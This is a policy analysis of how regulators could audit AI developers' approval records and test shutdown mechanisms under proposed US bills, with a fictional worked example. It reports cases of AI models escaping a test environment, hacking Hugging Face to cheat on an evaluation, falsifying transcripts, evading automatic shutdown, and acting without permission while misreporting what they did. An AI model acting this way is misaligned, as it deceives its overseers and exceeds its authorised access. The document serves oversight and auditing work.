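The Kill Switch Act's duty to maintain a shutdown capability does not mention training. The act would probably cover internal models at a company that also sells AI, since it defines the technology by the cost of computing, not by whether anybody outside the company can use it. A company could argue that the supply condition refers to "such technology", so a model nobody outside can use is exempt. The research model that did most of the damage in July was an internal model of this kind.

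An audit's scope should include training. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that a model OpenAI was training reached the internet in September, that the automatic shutdown failed, and that the model ran for two and a half hours after monitoring had flagged the breach. An audit limited to public service and internal use would not have tested that shutdown mechanism.

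### Events that open an audit

Under the Kill Switch Act, an emergency order requires a "covered incident", and the mandatory inspection comes only after an order. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Conduct that its developer or operator did not intend kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
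- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

These events count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill's definition requires "a controlled environment" that simulates real-world conditions. The bill does not define "other structured testing". Some exclusion is necessary because developers test whether they can get models to resist shutdown, and a duty to report every success would penalize the developers who test most rigorously.

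If the exclusion depends on what the company was doing at the time, OpenAI could reasonably argue that the escape of July 2026 would not have counted, because the company was running an evaluation. The models were working through ExploitGym, which is structured testing in any ordinary sense. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reports that the attack happened while OpenAI was testing the models' capabilities. The agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on that test.

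A regulator would start from the words "controlled environment". If red-teaming needs one, then "other" structured testing presumably does too, and an environment is no longer controlled once the agents have left it. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and its servers were real. In NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI AI Model Escapes Test Environment and Accesses Company Systems* (2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University explained that the sandbox had limited network access so that certain resources could be installed. OpenAI could call that connection part of a controlled design, and the regulator could reply that it was a gap in the environment from the start.

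The regulator's reading fits the bill's purpose better, since a law about loss of control would achieve little if it ignored systems that escape from their tests, but the text does not settle the matter. The drafters probably did not have this case in mind, because the draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident. A company facing fines of up to $20 million a day would take the question to court. Adding a sentence to the bill would settle the question, if it said that an incident falls outside testing as soon as the system reaches a network, account or computer that the test plan did not authorize.

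The incident would still have to match something on the list. Damage of $100 million looks unlikely. Concealment fits better because the agents falsified their transcripts, and loss of control fits better still.

The FRONTIER Act handles testing more carefully. Its "critical safety incidents" are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk. Only deception has an exception for tests, and only in an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior". The exception would not cover deception during an ExploitGym run, because ExploitGym measures hacking. A loss of control would count as an incident in any test, though the bill doesn't define the term.

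All of this assumes that the model exceeded 10^26 operations. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, so OpenAI would need to confirm his claim.

Under both bills, the company is the first to decide whether an incident has occurred. If staff classify an escape as ordinary test behavior, they will file no report and the regulator will not learn of it. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of events the company considered and decided not to report. The list would include OpenAI's alert of June 27, after which the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run.

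### Types, intervals and depth

Routine audits, such as the FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit, happen on a schedule. The first compliance audit would be due a year after enactment or 90 days after a company becomes large, whichever is later. The IVO would decide how often to report on a very large developer, but would have to do so at least every six months. These intervals suit questions that change slowly, such as whether reviewers have any real independence, but they are far too long for a restart. In July, the server outage, the resumption of evaluations and the break-in all happened within ten days.

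An audit after a material change covers whatever made the previous findings out of date. The Under Secretary could order an ad hoc assessment after a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights. A much more capable checkpoint that only staff use might not qualify, but the Under Secretary could still order an assessment to monitor a significant change in risk. If the IVO learns that an earlier favorable finding is no longer valid, it must send a supplemental report within seven days.

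An audit for cause follows an incident, a complaint or a suspicious record. The Kill Switch Act's inspection after an emergency order is an extreme example. The FRONTIER Act's ad hoc assessments could begin at any time, but they apply only to very large developers. For a merely large developer, the Under Secretary would have to wait for the yearly audit or find grounds for an emergency order.

Neither bill provides for unannounced audits. An IVO gets "timely access upon request", so the company always knows about a visit in advance. Surprise visits are most useful for checking whether the AI copies running match the company's list, because staff could fix any mismatch if they had a month's warning. They are less useful for reading old approvals, provided that the company cannot alter them. They also create a security risk, since a data center that admits anyone with a badge could let in an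 impostor. A workable compromise is to announce the week of the visit but not which records and systems the inspectors will choose.

The depth of an audit depends on why it began. In a routine year, an auditor might read the policies and a sample of the files behind them. After an incident, the summaries are in doubt, so the auditor needs the raw logs and tests on the system itself. Deeper audits also need more experts, so a regulator that promises full depth every time will probably not achieve it in any audit.

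### Published weights and copies abroad

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A downloaded copy runs on someone else's computers with no connection to the developer, so it keeps working if the developer shuts down its own service. The developer usually has no list of who has a copy. An audit of the developer cannot establish where these copies run, what safeguards their users have removed, or whether anyone could stop them.

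The Kill Switch Act might not cover a company that only publishes model weights, because it requires supply through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and a file download is not obviously similar. It could cover a cloud company that runs somebody else's published model, if the company earns $500 million a year from it. It would not cover smaller hosts or anyone who runs a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes. When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how developers release their weights, so a later rule could be broader.

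An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act extends by default to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them, so it doesn't cover someone unconnected to them who downloaded the weights. The bill also counts the computing used in the original training run toward a fine-tuned model's total. On a literal reading, a small firm that spends $500 adapting a published frontier model could therefore become a frontier developer and have to report incidents within 72 hours.

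An auditor can examine the decision to publish a model. That decision deserves more scrutiny than any other clearance because no shutdown mechanism can reverse it. The record should show that the reviewers tested the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them.

An audit can cover only some of the copies abroad. If a developer rents a data center in another country, it still controls the copies there, and an auditor can ask for the list of sites and watch the company shut the copies down remotely. American officials would need the host country's permission to inspect the building. Neither method works for stolen copies. The auditor can look for signs of the theft in the developer's logs, but police and intelligence agencies have to find and stop the copies.

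### A sample scope for one developer

Larkfield is a fictional company. Over the past 36 months it has earned $2.4 billion and spent $4 billion on AI, and last year its models brought in $900 million. It sells access to Kestrel, which took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train. Only its own engineers use Heron (6 × 10^25), which Larkfield halted and restarted in March. It has published the weights of Wren (2 × 10^25).

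Kestrel makes Larkfield a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, so Larkfield has a yearly compliance audit but no IVO. Heron and Wren are below the act's threshold. At $3 per chip-hour, Kestrel's computing would cost about $310 million, Heron's $125 million and Wren's $42 million. The Kill Switch Act would therefore cover Kestrel, arguably Heron, and not Wren. The table below lists the scope a regulator ought to want, and its last column shows how much of that the bills would allow.

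| Item | Scope of Larkfield's audit | Basis in the bills |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Kestrel, Heron and every checkpoint of either that ran in the past 12 months; Wren up to the day of publication | FRONTIER Act for Kestrel only |
| Activities | Training, internal use and public service | FRONTIER Act for Kestrel's release and internal use; no routine audit of decisions to continue training |
| Approvals | Every refusal, override and restart, plus 60 other clearances drawn at random | FRONTIER Act for Kestrel, as far as its framework covers them |
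| Shutdown | One test a year for Kestrel and one for Heron, with a search for unlisted copies | No express power to order routine tests |
| Events that open an extra audit | An escape from a test environment, a failed shutdown, a large jump in capability, or a planned restart | Kill Switch Act inspection after an emergency order; Larkfield is too small for ad hoc assessments |
| Notice | 30 days for the yearly audit; one further visit without notice | No power to visit unannounced |
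| Depth | Policies and sampled files each year; raw logs and interviews for the March restart and any later incident | FRONTIER Act access for Kestrel's compliance audit; Kill Switch Act subpoenas about shutdown capability and incidents |
| Outside the scope | Copies of Wren on other people's computers, and stolen copies of any model | Neither bill gives an auditor of Larkfield access to them |

The sample of 60 is large enough to catch a common failing. If 5% of Larkfield's clearances lacked an evaluation result, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them. The sample could easily miss a single improper approval, so the audit covers every override and restart.

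## Checking the records of who approved what

Larkfield's auditor would learn little from 60 clearance records if each were an email containing only the word "approved". The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would not clearly prohibit such records. A large developer's framework would have to describe its reviews before release and internal use, but the bill's list of framework contents does not include a written record of each decision. The Under Secretary could require one, using the power the bill gives that office to set minimum requirements for frameworks.

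The company would also have to keep the records long enough for someone to read them. Under the bill, a large developer would keep its yearly audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. That duty doesn't cover the clearance records behind the report. Weak retention rules are an old problem. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from the U.S. Commerce Department's NTIA, quotes the researcher Alex Engler, who found that many agencies cannot require companies to keep their data, code, models and technical documentation.

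### What belongs in the record

The table below imagines a good record of Larkfield's decision to let its engineers use Heron.

| Part of the record | Heron's entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Hashes of the weights, the standing instructions, the tool settings and the monitoring software | Whether staff used the version that the reviewers approved |
| Use | Coding by 400 engineers, without internet access | Whether anybody used Heron for something else |
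| Evidence | Every run of 14 evaluations, including two failures | Whether the company kept only the best runs |
| Conditions | Monitoring of every session; a new review after 30 days | Whether the monitor was on and the review took place |
| People and times | Who advised, who decided, and when each of them opened and signed the file | Whether the approver had time to read it |
| Dissent | A security engineer wanted a pilot with 20 people | Whether anybody answered the objection |
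| Outcome | Approved, although the safety team advised waiting two weeks | Whether the decision was an override |

The hash in the top row is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. An auditor can compute the hash of the running copy and compare it with the one in the record.

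A model's name is a poor way to identify it in an audit. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic told METR about unreleased systems called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that METR understood the company used different codenames internally. The different names did no harm in a study of research speed, but an auditor who had only the names given to METR could not match a model to its approval.

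Hash checks can also be too strict. Engineers often store weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, and the smaller copy has a new hash even if it behaves almost identically. The record should therefore list each conversion, with the hashes before and after it and the name of whoever tested the result. Otherwise the auditor will waste time investigating models that only appear to be unapproved.

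The entry for people should name the reviewers who took part. OpenAI wrote in November that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations at each stage and that a board committee may oversee them, so an auditor can't tell from a policy document alone who reviewed a particular model. The record may also have to begin well before anyone proposes a release, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" capability threshold, whatever the company plans to do with it.

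An auditor can see that the leadership overrode its advisers only if the company stores the advice separately from the decision. If the two groups revise a single document until everyone will sign it, the advisers may soften their recommendation when they learn what the leadership wants, and the final version will look unanimous. The advisers should sign and file their recommendation before the leadership responds to it.

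### A refusal: GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorization and communication of its actions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It was also less inclined than earlier models to slack off when tasks got hard, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions.

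The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Journal's report did not name. An auditor would ask for both evaluations, the scores, the pass marks and the date OpenAI set them. Jain's "bar" is convincing evidence of a working review if it existed before the results came in. If the company set it afterwards, the same reviewers could lower it for the next model.

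OpenAI deserves credit for giving up a product launch on the eve of its own developer conference. The decision also shows why a refusal has to be specific about which use it covers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model for more reinforcement learning. Because the model misreports its own actions, this training needs its own clearance, with conditions on monitoring. Letting staff use the shelved version would need another clearance.

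Many refusals are less explicit than this one. Besides the two formal requests for delay, Not For Private Gain quotes Zico Kolter as saying that OpenAI's board committee asked for information or more data before its final review on many other occasions. Such a request can delay a model for weeks without anyone recording a refusal. A log would capture these cases if each entry began when somebody proposed a step, rather than when somebody decided on it. The auditor could then ask what happened to every proposal that never reached a decision.

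### Getting a complete list

The regulator first requests all clearance records from the past 12 months, including refusals, overrides and withdrawn proposals. The list may be long. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI assessed individual workloads before allowing them to resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and each assessment was a clearance. Suppose Larkfield hands over 2,000 entries.

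Larkfield wrote the list, so the auditor has to test it against data that the company collects for other purposes. The best source is the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips. It records when each job began, how long it ran, how many chips it used and who started it. For each job that trained or ran a model, the auditor obtains the hash of the weights the job loaded and looks for a clearance with the same hash and an earlier date. Somebody has to explain every job without a match, though it is not necessarily a violation, since an engineer may just have been testing a repaired machine.

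Access logs are better evidence of internal use. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) calls the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees one of the most useful dates in METR's study, because it placed unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. At Larkfield, the auditor would compare that day with the approval date. If 300 engineers were already using Heron on January 12 and the approver didn't sign until January 19, the review was a formality.

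Auditors can use cloud bills to find an entire training run missing from a company's records. Suppose cloud providers charged Larkfield for 180 million chip-hours last year, but its scheduler recorded only 171 million. At 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, the missing 9 million chip-hours equal about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, roughly two-thirds of the compute used to train Wren. Idle machines may explain the gap, because providers charge for reserved chips whether or not anybody uses them. If so, Larkfield should be able to prove it with the providers' usage data.

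But auditors can't find small deployments from bills. A model that runs on 16 chips all year uses about 140,000 chip-hours, less than 0.1% of Larkfield's total. The checkpoint that OpenAI's staff overlooked in July had little traffic, so an auditor with only the bills would have overlooked it too.

All of these tests require logs. Help Net Security reports that in August OpenAI was still improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs, so an auditor that month might have found unintended gaps. A company that owns its data centers also has no cloud bill to check, so the auditor can use chip purchases and electricity meters instead, which give a much rougher estimate of its computing use.

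### Logs that reveal tampering

A complete list is of little use if somebody can rewrite it the night before the audit. Hashes help here as well. In a hash chain, each new entry includes the hash of the one before it:

h(n) = H(entry(n), h(n−1))

Here H is the hash function and h(n) is the hash of the nth entry together with everything before it. If a manager changes an entry from March, its hash changes and none of the later entries match any more.

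The manager could recompute the rest of the chain in a few seconds. To prevent this, the company has to leave a copy of the latest hash with somebody it does not control. It could send the hash every evening to the regulator, or to a timestamping service that signs it with the date and time. The hash reveals nothing about the entries. In 1995 the timestamping firm Surety began printing such a hash every week in the notices of the New York Times, reasoning that nobody could alter every copy of the paper.

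A Merkle tree makes it easier to check single entries. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, called the root, remains. A tree with about a million entries has 20 levels, so Larkfield can prove that a clearance belongs to the log by showing only that clearance and 20 hashes. The auditor hashes these together and compares the result with the root that the regulator already holds. Web browsers rely on public logs of this design to detect improperly issued website certificates. The design appeals to AI developers because an auditor can verify one record without reading the others.

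Neither method can prove that staff entered every event or that their entries were true. If leaders approve a release by telephone and nobody logs the call, the chain remains intact. A false test score stays in the log permanently with a valid timestamp. The timestamp proves only that an entry existed by a certain time. If somebody approved Heron on January 12 and logged the decision a week later, the entry would be valid and dated January 19, and auditors could detect the delay only from the access logs.

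Regulators should still require these logs, because they are cheap and rule out the easiest fraud. But the comparison with schedulers and bills does more to show that the records are complete, so a regulator that can do only one should choose the comparison.

### How many records to read

Nobody can rebuild 2,000 decisions, so the auditor draws a sample. Suppose a share p of the records is defective. One random record is sound with probability 1 − p, and n records are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one defective record is therefore:

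1 − (1 − p)^n

Larkfield's sample of 60 is based on the chance of drawing at least one defective record. If 5% of the records are defective, 59 draws are enough to make that chance 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. If only 1% are defective, the auditor needs 299 records for the same chance. The formula treats the draws as independent, which is accurate enough when the sample is a small part of the list.

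Finding no defects in a random sample of 59 of the 2,000 records lets an auditor say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the records are defective. Even so, a 4% defect rate would mean 80 bad clearances. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every defect. If 5% of the records are defective and the auditor misses one defect in five, the chance of catching any in the sample falls from 95% to about 91%.

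Random sampling will probably miss a rare and grave decision. If Larkfield's leaders overruled the safety team once in those 2,000 decisions, a sample of 59 would include that case about 3% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the auditor would have to read 1,900 records. Larkfield's audit therefore covers every override and restart.

That works only if the company labels its overrides, so the auditor should also search for decisions that look like unlabeled ones. Examples are an approval that came four minutes after the test results, a refusal followed within days by approval of a nearly identical checkpoint, a condition that someone later deleted, or a signature from someone who never opened the file. The auditor must select the records both for these searches and for the random sample. The searches cannot replace the sample, because they find only the failings that the auditor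 has thought of and don't measure how common defects are.

### Rebuilding a decision

For each record in the sample, the auditor tries to reconstruct what happened. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes a method for this. In a proof drill, a team has a fixed time to rebuild one recent case from existing records so that an outsider can follow it from beginning to end. The drill doesn't involve shutting anything down. Bouzoukas suggests starting with 72 hours for some kinds of work and adjusting the limit to the risk.

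The file needs a timestamped trail of what happened, a description of the exact system in force at the time, the sources of the main inputs, and a named person responsible for the review, along with the checks made and any later changes. Bouzoukas was writing about companies that use AI for decisions such as which customer complaint to handle first, but the method suits clearances well. For Heron it might go like this:

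1. On Monday morning the auditor picks the clearance for internal use. Larkfield has until Thursday morning to deliver the file.
2. The auditor computes the hash of the stored weights and compares it with the hash in the clearance.
3. The auditor recalculates the scores in the summary from the raw evaluation logs.
4. Larkfield's staff rerun two evaluations while the auditor watches. A model's answers vary, so they repeat each one several times and see whether the recorded score falls within the spread.
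5. The auditor puts the results, the objections, the signatures and the first use of Heron on a single timeline.
6. The auditor compares the conditions with the monitoring logs of the following month.

Anything that Larkfield's staff write after Monday morning is an explanation, not a record, and the auditor should file it separately.

Bouzoukas treats a failed drill as a sign of a weak control that should be fixed and retested, not as proof of wrongdoing. That is fair for a first failure, but a company that repeatedly fails to reconstruct its overrides while its routine approvals are in perfect order deserves more suspicion.

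Even a successful drill can miss flaws in the evaluations behind an approval. Before OpenAI gave staff its long-running model, it ran its existing evaluations, which missed new kinds of failure that appeared only in use. An auditor who reconstructed that approval from the records might well have found every document in place. Finding the defect in the evaluations takes somebody who knows what a good evaluation of such a model would look like.

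### Interviews and findings

The auditor interviews the signers after reading the file, when it is easier to notice an answer that doesn't fit. Each signer should be alone. Useful questions are concrete: which results did you see before you signed, what score would have made you refuse, who told you about the deadline? The people who ran the tests often know more than the people who signed, and anyone who objected should have a chance to explain why. (Protection for such witnesses is a matter of its own.)

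Even honest staff can give misleading answers. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express, but METR estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of about two. Both figures could be right, since a person can write code much faster and still have to wait for a training run. Auditors should therefore use interviews to help interpret documents, not to replace them.

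The findings should separate bad paperwork from bad decisions. A missing signature on a sound approval is a minor defect. An approval without the required test is serious, and a falsified score should be reported to the regulator the same day. Each finding should state how many records the auditor read and how they were chosen, because three defects in 60 random records mean something different from three defects in 60 records picked because they looked suspicious.

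The FRONTIER Act would have the yearly auditor describe whether the company "substantially complied" with its framework and explain any material deviation. OpenAI's framework lets the leadership reject its advisers' recommendations. Such an override complies with the framework, so a compliance auditor could leave it out of the report. An IVO, which judges whether the company's governance is adequate, would have more reason to include it. The Under Secretary could remove this discretion by requiring every audit report to list overrides.

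### What METR found in Anthropic's internal data

The closest known equivalent to such an audit took place at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, when METR studied how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR worked much as a records auditor would, though it was not checking who had approved what. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR's list of sources: benchmark scores of unreleased models, computing data, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and documents, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

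METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, and that other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

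Auditors can learn more from comparing Anthropic's public and private risk reports than from the speedup estimate itself. Anthropic had published a risk report in August and given METR a private version. According to Brinsa, the public report put the speedup at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private one gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

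The public sentence was defensible, given what Anthropic believed. But a reader would not have guessed how close the estimate was to two, which matters when a safety policy depends on a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A clearance record should therefore contain the full estimate, including its range and the doubts of the people who made it. Auditors should always ask for the internal version of anything the company has published.

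Earlier reviewers had access to less evidence. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and its questions were too coarse. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different part of the August report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they had only the company's internal report. Reviewers who see only a report can find weak arguments in it, but they can't discover that the underlying data support a different conclusion.

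Even the deepest of these reviews fell short of an audit. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. METR changed its view of what might slow the research several times as it received more detailed information, so an auditor who left after one week could have reached the wrong conclusion. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish publicly acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, KSL reports. Zvi wants Congress to obtain the full report of about 100 pages, by subpoena if necessary.

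### How drug inspectors check electronic records

Drug makers have been subject to rules on electronic records since 1997, when the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued 21 CFR Part 11. The regulation requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that log the date and time whenever somebody creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry. Each electronic signature must appear with the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Inspectors can read and copy the audit trail.

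An AI regulator could copy most of this almost word for word, but it should expect companies to complain about the burden. After such complaints, the FDA announced in 2003 that it would not normally enforce some parts of the regulation, including the specific audit-trail requirement. Companies still had to follow the underlying record-keeping rules.

The FDA relies more on inspectors who compare the files on a laboratory's computers with the official paperwork than on hash chains or outside timestamps, which the regulation does not require. In 2005, inspectors at Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, found that electronic test data did not match the printed results and that staff had replaced failing results with passing ones. The company recalled its entire product line and filed for bankruptcy that year. In its 2018 guidance on data integrity, the FDA wrote that it was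 seeing such violations increasingly often. Typical findings include shared passwords, disabled audit trails and deleted files.

Drug inspectors have some advantages over AI auditors. They can enter a plant and open the raw data themselves, and a drug has an official specification with limits that the manufacturer cannot quietly change. AI developers mostly choose their own tests and pass marks, so an AI auditor has to check when the developer chose them as well as whether the model passed.

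Some analysts in drug laboratories ran unofficial tests of a sample and started the official test only when they liked the result. An AI developer could do the same with an evaluation. If a model has a 30% chance of passing on each attempt, five attempts give it an 83% chance of passing at least once, and the clearance record might contain only the run that passed. Drug inspectors caught this by looking for test files that were missing from the official record. An AI auditor can count the evaluation jobs in the scheduler. If the scheduler lists five and the clearance record contains one, Larkfield has to produce the other four.

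## Testing whether a shutdown mechanism works

Larkfield's records might include a fully signed shutdown plan and a report that last year's test went well, but an auditor who has read both still doesn't know whether the company could stop Heron tonight. In September 2026, a training run that OpenAI expected to stop automatically kept going. The only way to find out whether a shutdown mechanism works is to use it and measure what happens.

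### Where a system can be stopped

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes several levels at which somebody could interrupt an AI system, from hardware and buildings to software and networks. Each level has an owner who can carry out a shutdown order, and that owner may not be the developer. The action at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network engineer can block one address or cut the links between many, and a data center operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

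The table below applies this idea to six layers.

| Layer | Who controls it | What stops | Side effects and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | The developer, or a business customer for its own staff | One user's access | Colleagues who share the account lose access; a banned user may open another |
| Credentials (passwords and access keys) | Whoever issued them, often another company | An agent's access to a tool or database | Other programs that use the same key fail; the model itself keeps running |
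| Model service | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | All answers from one model | Every product built on the model fails |
| Computing job | The developer's infrastructure team | One training run, evaluation or group of agents | Unsaved work is lost; programs that an agent has already started may continue |
| Network | The developer, the cloud company or an internet provider | Contact with the outside | The model runs on inside, and engineers may lose their remote controls |
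| Data center power | The building's operator | Everything in the building | Unrelated customers go down; evidence in the machines' memory disappears |

A shutdown mechanism does not have to be a single switch, though the lack of one is a common objection to the whole idea. Airlines can ground a whole fleet without a button, but they need a list of aircraft, a way to reach every crew and somebody with the authority to give the order. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says there is no red button for AI because powerful systems run across many machines. The Indian Express (2026) adds that data centers have backup systems to keep work going through an outage. Both are right, so a regulator should be wary of any company that says it "has a kill switch".

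An AI developer needs similar layers, and the right combination depends on the emergency. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a criminal who uses a commercial model, whom the developer can block by account or address, with an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge. Stopping the escaped agent may require several broad measures by companies that have never worked together. Anyone issuing an order first needs to know where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to verify the result. An auditor can test this cheaply by giving Larkfield a made-up incident and timing how long its staff take to answer these questions.

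Some newer products work on several layers. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, session or agent, or an entire company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs, according to Axios. Others want the switch in the hardware. The Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with a valid license. In TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, argued that safety work in software assumes the hardware will carry out its commands. His point is fair, but redesigning chips could take years, so for now auditors will mostly test software and the people who operate it.

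### What the proposals would require

The Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary of Homeland Security require companies to maintain four capabilities: to stop inference, cut off users' access, shut the technology down, and suspend any account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives doesn't specify what shutting down involves beyond stopping inference. It could mean ending the computing jobs, deleting the running copies or cutting the power, and each would need its own test. The four capabilities also don't expressly include revoking an agent's credentials or isolating it from the network, although locking out an agent with a stolen password may be more urgent than switching it off.

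The bill also lists gentler measures. A company could slow a model down, limit its users or computing power, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, or move the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary would have to consider requiring these measures, along with the risk that they disrupt critical infrastructure, but could decide against them. That would be a mistake, because an engineer who can only shut a model down completely will hesitate to do so on a doubtful alert, and would find it much easier to slow the model to a tenth of its speed for an hour.

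California has considered ongoing verification, the most demanding kind of testing. Governor Newsom's September order asked for recommendations on a kill switch whose efficacy an IVO would verify "on an ongoing basis", Random Length News reports. The November plan refers to periodic tests by independent technical bodies. A yearly visit can include a large drill, but it would miss a fault that appears the following week. An IVO with a live feed of small automatic tests would notice that fault within hours, though it might never discover that the night shift doesn't know whom to call. The state should ask for both drills and automatic tests when it turns the plan into a bill.

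### Agreeing on the claim

Nobody can test the claim "Heron has a kill switch", because it doesn't specify what the switch does. Larkfield and its auditor could instead agree to test this claim: "At any hour, within five minutes of an order from the duty manager, every copy of Heron on computers that Larkfield owns or rents stops producing output, and the logs survive." This version defines when timing starts and stops, which copies count and what must remain for investigators.

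OpenAI's Control Room takes up to 35 seconds from receiving a stop order to preventing a job from making further progress, the company says in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The delay comes from a cache, which stores permissions temporarily so that the system doesn't have to check each request afresh. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the job's own program may keep running without the model after the stop. If an agent had started a program that deletes files, the deletions could continue, and a test that measured only model output would count the stop as a success.

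The 35-second figure, the only precise halt time OpenAI has published, also applies only to its research computers. OpenAI says it can take down models in its public services quickly but doesn't say how quickly, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. The Kill Switch Act is mostly about products with customers. A regulator that quoted 35 seconds as OpenAI's general shutdown time would be claiming more than OpenAI does.

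Still, the design is good. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the stop in the software that runs the models because code for individual experiments changes often and belongs to many teams. If Control Room breaks down, the models refuse all requests until it is back, which engineers call failing closed. Diario TI reports that this already worked for all frontier research jobs in November and that OpenAI continually searches for models running outside the system. An auditor could test each of these statements separately. OpenAI has not published independent test results or a count of how often it has used the system.

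### Choosing the test

The cheapest test that could prove the claim false should come first.

| Test | What Larkfield would do for Heron | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paper review | Show the auditor the plan, the on-call list and who has permission to order a stop | Anything that works on paper only |
| Component test | Stop a small job on a few spare chips, or revoke a dummy credential | Faults that appear only at full scale |
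| Partial drill | Stop all copies of Heron in one data center | Copies elsewhere, and coordination between sites |
| Full drill | Stop every copy everywhere | How people behave in a real crisis |

A regulator can fail a plan just by reading it, for example if only two people may order a halt and both are on the same flight. But a company shouldn't be able to pass on paperwork alone. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, suggests asking who may stop an agent outside business hours and when somebody last exercised that procedure from end to end. He thinks most organizations that use agents could name a policy but couldn't say when they last exercised it.

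Partial drills are the best choice for most purposes, provided that the auditor doesn't assume the result scales in proportion to the number of machines. A stop signal that reaches 200 machines in ten seconds may take much longer to reach 20,000, or may overload the server that sends it. Only a full drill can show whether this happens, and it is also the most likely to expose a forgotten copy.

### Running a drill

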